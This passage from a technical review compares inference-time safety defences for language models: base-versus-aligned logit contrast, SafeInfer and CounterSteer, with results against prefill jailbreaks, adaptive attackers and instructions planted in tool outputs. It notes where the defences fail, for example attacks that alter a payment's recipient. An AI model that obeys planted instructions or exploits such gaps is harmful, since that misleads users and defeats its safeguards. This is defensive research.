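ROSE's results on Qwen fit this explanation. It blocked none of the nested scenarios and 12% of the requests in other languages, compared with 3% and 14% without a defence. On Llama, it raised the two rates by 48 and 39 percentage points, so the safety prompt presumably kept some influence there. Comparing the two runs' logits on attacked prompts would test the explanation directly.

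Contrasting two models can preserve a difference that two prompts lose. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, compared a safety-trained Llama model with its base model, the version from before that training. Both models receive the attack, but only one has learned to refuse. For every token that the base model considers more probable, the software subtracts

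$$\alpha\left(z^{\text{base}}-z^{\text{aligned}}\right)$$

from the aligned model's logit. This is the usual output-contrast formula, except that it only lowers scores and never raises them.

In a test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the contrast reduced the success rate of prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply, from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most ability scores changed by about a point or less. MMLU fell from 68.0 to 66.8, and the score on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, fell from 53.3 to 48.6. The nine benchmarks didn't include an over-refusal test, so the model may have become too cautious without the scores showing it.

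Bach and colleagues also measured how the difference between the two models changes over a reply. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions. The divergence started at about 1.8 and fell to about 0.5, which suggests that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens. With the contrast, it started at about 10 and was still about 6 later in the reply. The contrast therefore kept affecting predictions after the opening, when two prompts followed by the same partial reply might lead to nearly the same predictions.

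The method requires keeping both models in memory, which takes about 32 gigabytes for two 8B models. Bach and colleagues considered that impractical for deployment and used the contrast mainly to test their explanation before developing a training method. A developer also needs access to the base model, which some companies don't release.

### Using both methods together

Combining the two methods might help if an attack defeats them in different ways. *SafeInfer* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024) first adds a vector to the activations, then contrasts the steered model's output with that of a deliberately harmful model.

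The vector comes from averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over examples of harmful questions with safe answers. The harmful model is a copy fine-tuned on about 100 harmful answers. At each step, the software takes the larger of the two models' probabilities for each token, rescales these values to sum to 1, and subtracts 0.99 times the result from the steered model's probabilities.

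Suppose the steered model gives "Sorry" a probability of 30% and "Sure" 70%, while the harmful model gives them 5% and 95%. The larger values for each word are 30% and 95%, which become 24% and 76% after rescaling. The final scores are about 0.06 for "Sorry" and −0.05 for "Sure", so the model starts to refuse even though "Sure" was originally more than twice as likely.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested each stage alone. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, so lower is better. The figures for direct questions are averages over six question sets, and the last two columns show a type of attack that asks for the answer as a set of instructions:

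| | Direct, Llama 2 | Direct, Mistral | Attack, Llama 2 | Attack, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30 | 59 | 87 | 58 |
| Vector only | 20 | 56 | 88 | 58 |
| Contrast only | 4 | 35 | 28 | 48 |
| Both | 3 | 32 | 17 | 46 |

The output contrast provided most of the protection. The vector alone had no effect on the attack, but adding it to the contrast reduced harmful answers from 28% to 17% on Llama 2. The vector may have raised some refusals high enough in the model's ranking of likely responses for the contrast to move them to the top. On Mistral, the combination was hardly better than the contrast alone.

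On Llama 2, the complete method also lowered the average success rate of five families of jailbreak from 38% to 3% on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Over-refusal on XSTest rose only from 18% to 20%.

These results don't show that output contrast is generally stronger than activation steering. The steering vector is a plain average with no negative side to subtract, so it probably contains much besides safety. The output contrast has an unusually strong negative side, because a model trained to give harmful answers should misbehave more reliably than one merely given an unsafe prompt. Banerjee and colleagues also took the examples they used for fitting from HarmEval, one of their six question sets, so the results on that set may be too favourable.

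### Attackers who respond to the defence

Attackers can learn from their failures, which a fixed set of attacks doesn't test. Dang and colleagues left adaptive attacks, and attacks spread over several turns, for future work. Assogba and colleagues included an adaptive attack, in which a second model revises its prompts based on the target's replies. This attack made all four undefended models much less safe. CC-Delta's advantage over Contrastive Activation Addition was larger against it than against the fixed attacks.

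Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, tested a steering vector more thoroughly, on a different problem. An assistant that searches the web or opens documents may follow instructions that an attacker has planted there, as if they came from the user. CareCompanion would face this risk if it read web pages or patients' uploaded files.

CounterSteer's vector comes from pairs of episodes in which the model either follows or resists an instruction hidden in a document. While the model reads, CounterSteer subtracts the vector from the activation at every token that came from a tool, such as a search engine or an email reader, and then restores each activation to its original length. It doesn't steer the user's message, the system prompt or the reply.

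The vector is always applied to tokens that came from a tool, so there is no gate for an attacker to fool. The software identifies those tokens by their source, which an attacker can't change by rewording the text. A constant vector also does less harm on tool output than it would on a user's question, because a model rarely needs to obey a document to use its contents.

Russinovich tested five models on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and online tasks with planted instructions. The last column gives the rate of success on tasks without an attack, relative to the undefended model:

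| Model | Attacks that succeed, undefended | Attacks that succeed, steered | Ordinary tasks, relative to undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

Better prompting helped much less than the vector. In a separate run on gpt-oss-20b, 27% of attacks succeeded with a reminder in the prompt and 42% with the untrusted text marked, compared with 9% with the vector.

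An adaptive attacker, which kept rewriting the planted text in response to the defended model, succeeded more often. Its success rate was 67% on undefended gpt-oss-20b and 73% on undefended Qwen3-30B, but the vector reduced these to 17.5% and 18.8%. When Russinovich gave an attacking program the exact vector and strength, it succeeded in 2 of 52 cases. The defense evidently doesn't depend on keeping the vector secret, at least against the attacks in these tests.

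Steering did more harm when the model had to reason about the steered text itself. When the test questions were inside a tool result, gpt-oss-20b's multiple-choice accuracy fell by 10.8 points and its IFEval accuracy by 15.2, though its maths score didn't change. Two random vectors of matching size harmed ordinary tasks more than CounterSteer's vector did, so much of the damage probably comes from disturbing the activations in any direction. A developer would need to check that CareCompanion can still read a medicine leaflet correctly.

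As on AxBench, good detection didn't guarantee good steering. One candidate direction clearly separated attacks that the model followed from those it resisted, but steering along it left the success rate at 30%. Russinovich concludes that the direction represents the outcome of the model's decision, not its cause. In another small trial, AlphaSteer did worse than the fixed vector, so adapting to the input doesn't always help.

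CounterSteer was much weaker against attacks that alter a detail of an action the user requested, such as the recipient of a payment. In a search over many wordings, at least one wording succeeded in 13 of 18 cases, compared with 3 of 18 for attacks that tried to trigger a different action. Simple classifiers could barely predict from the planted text's activations whether the model would adopt the altered detail. They predicted it well only once the model was writing that detail, and steering at that stage didn't help either. Attacks on a version of the model fine-tuned to resist planted instructions succeeded in only 1 of the 18 cases.
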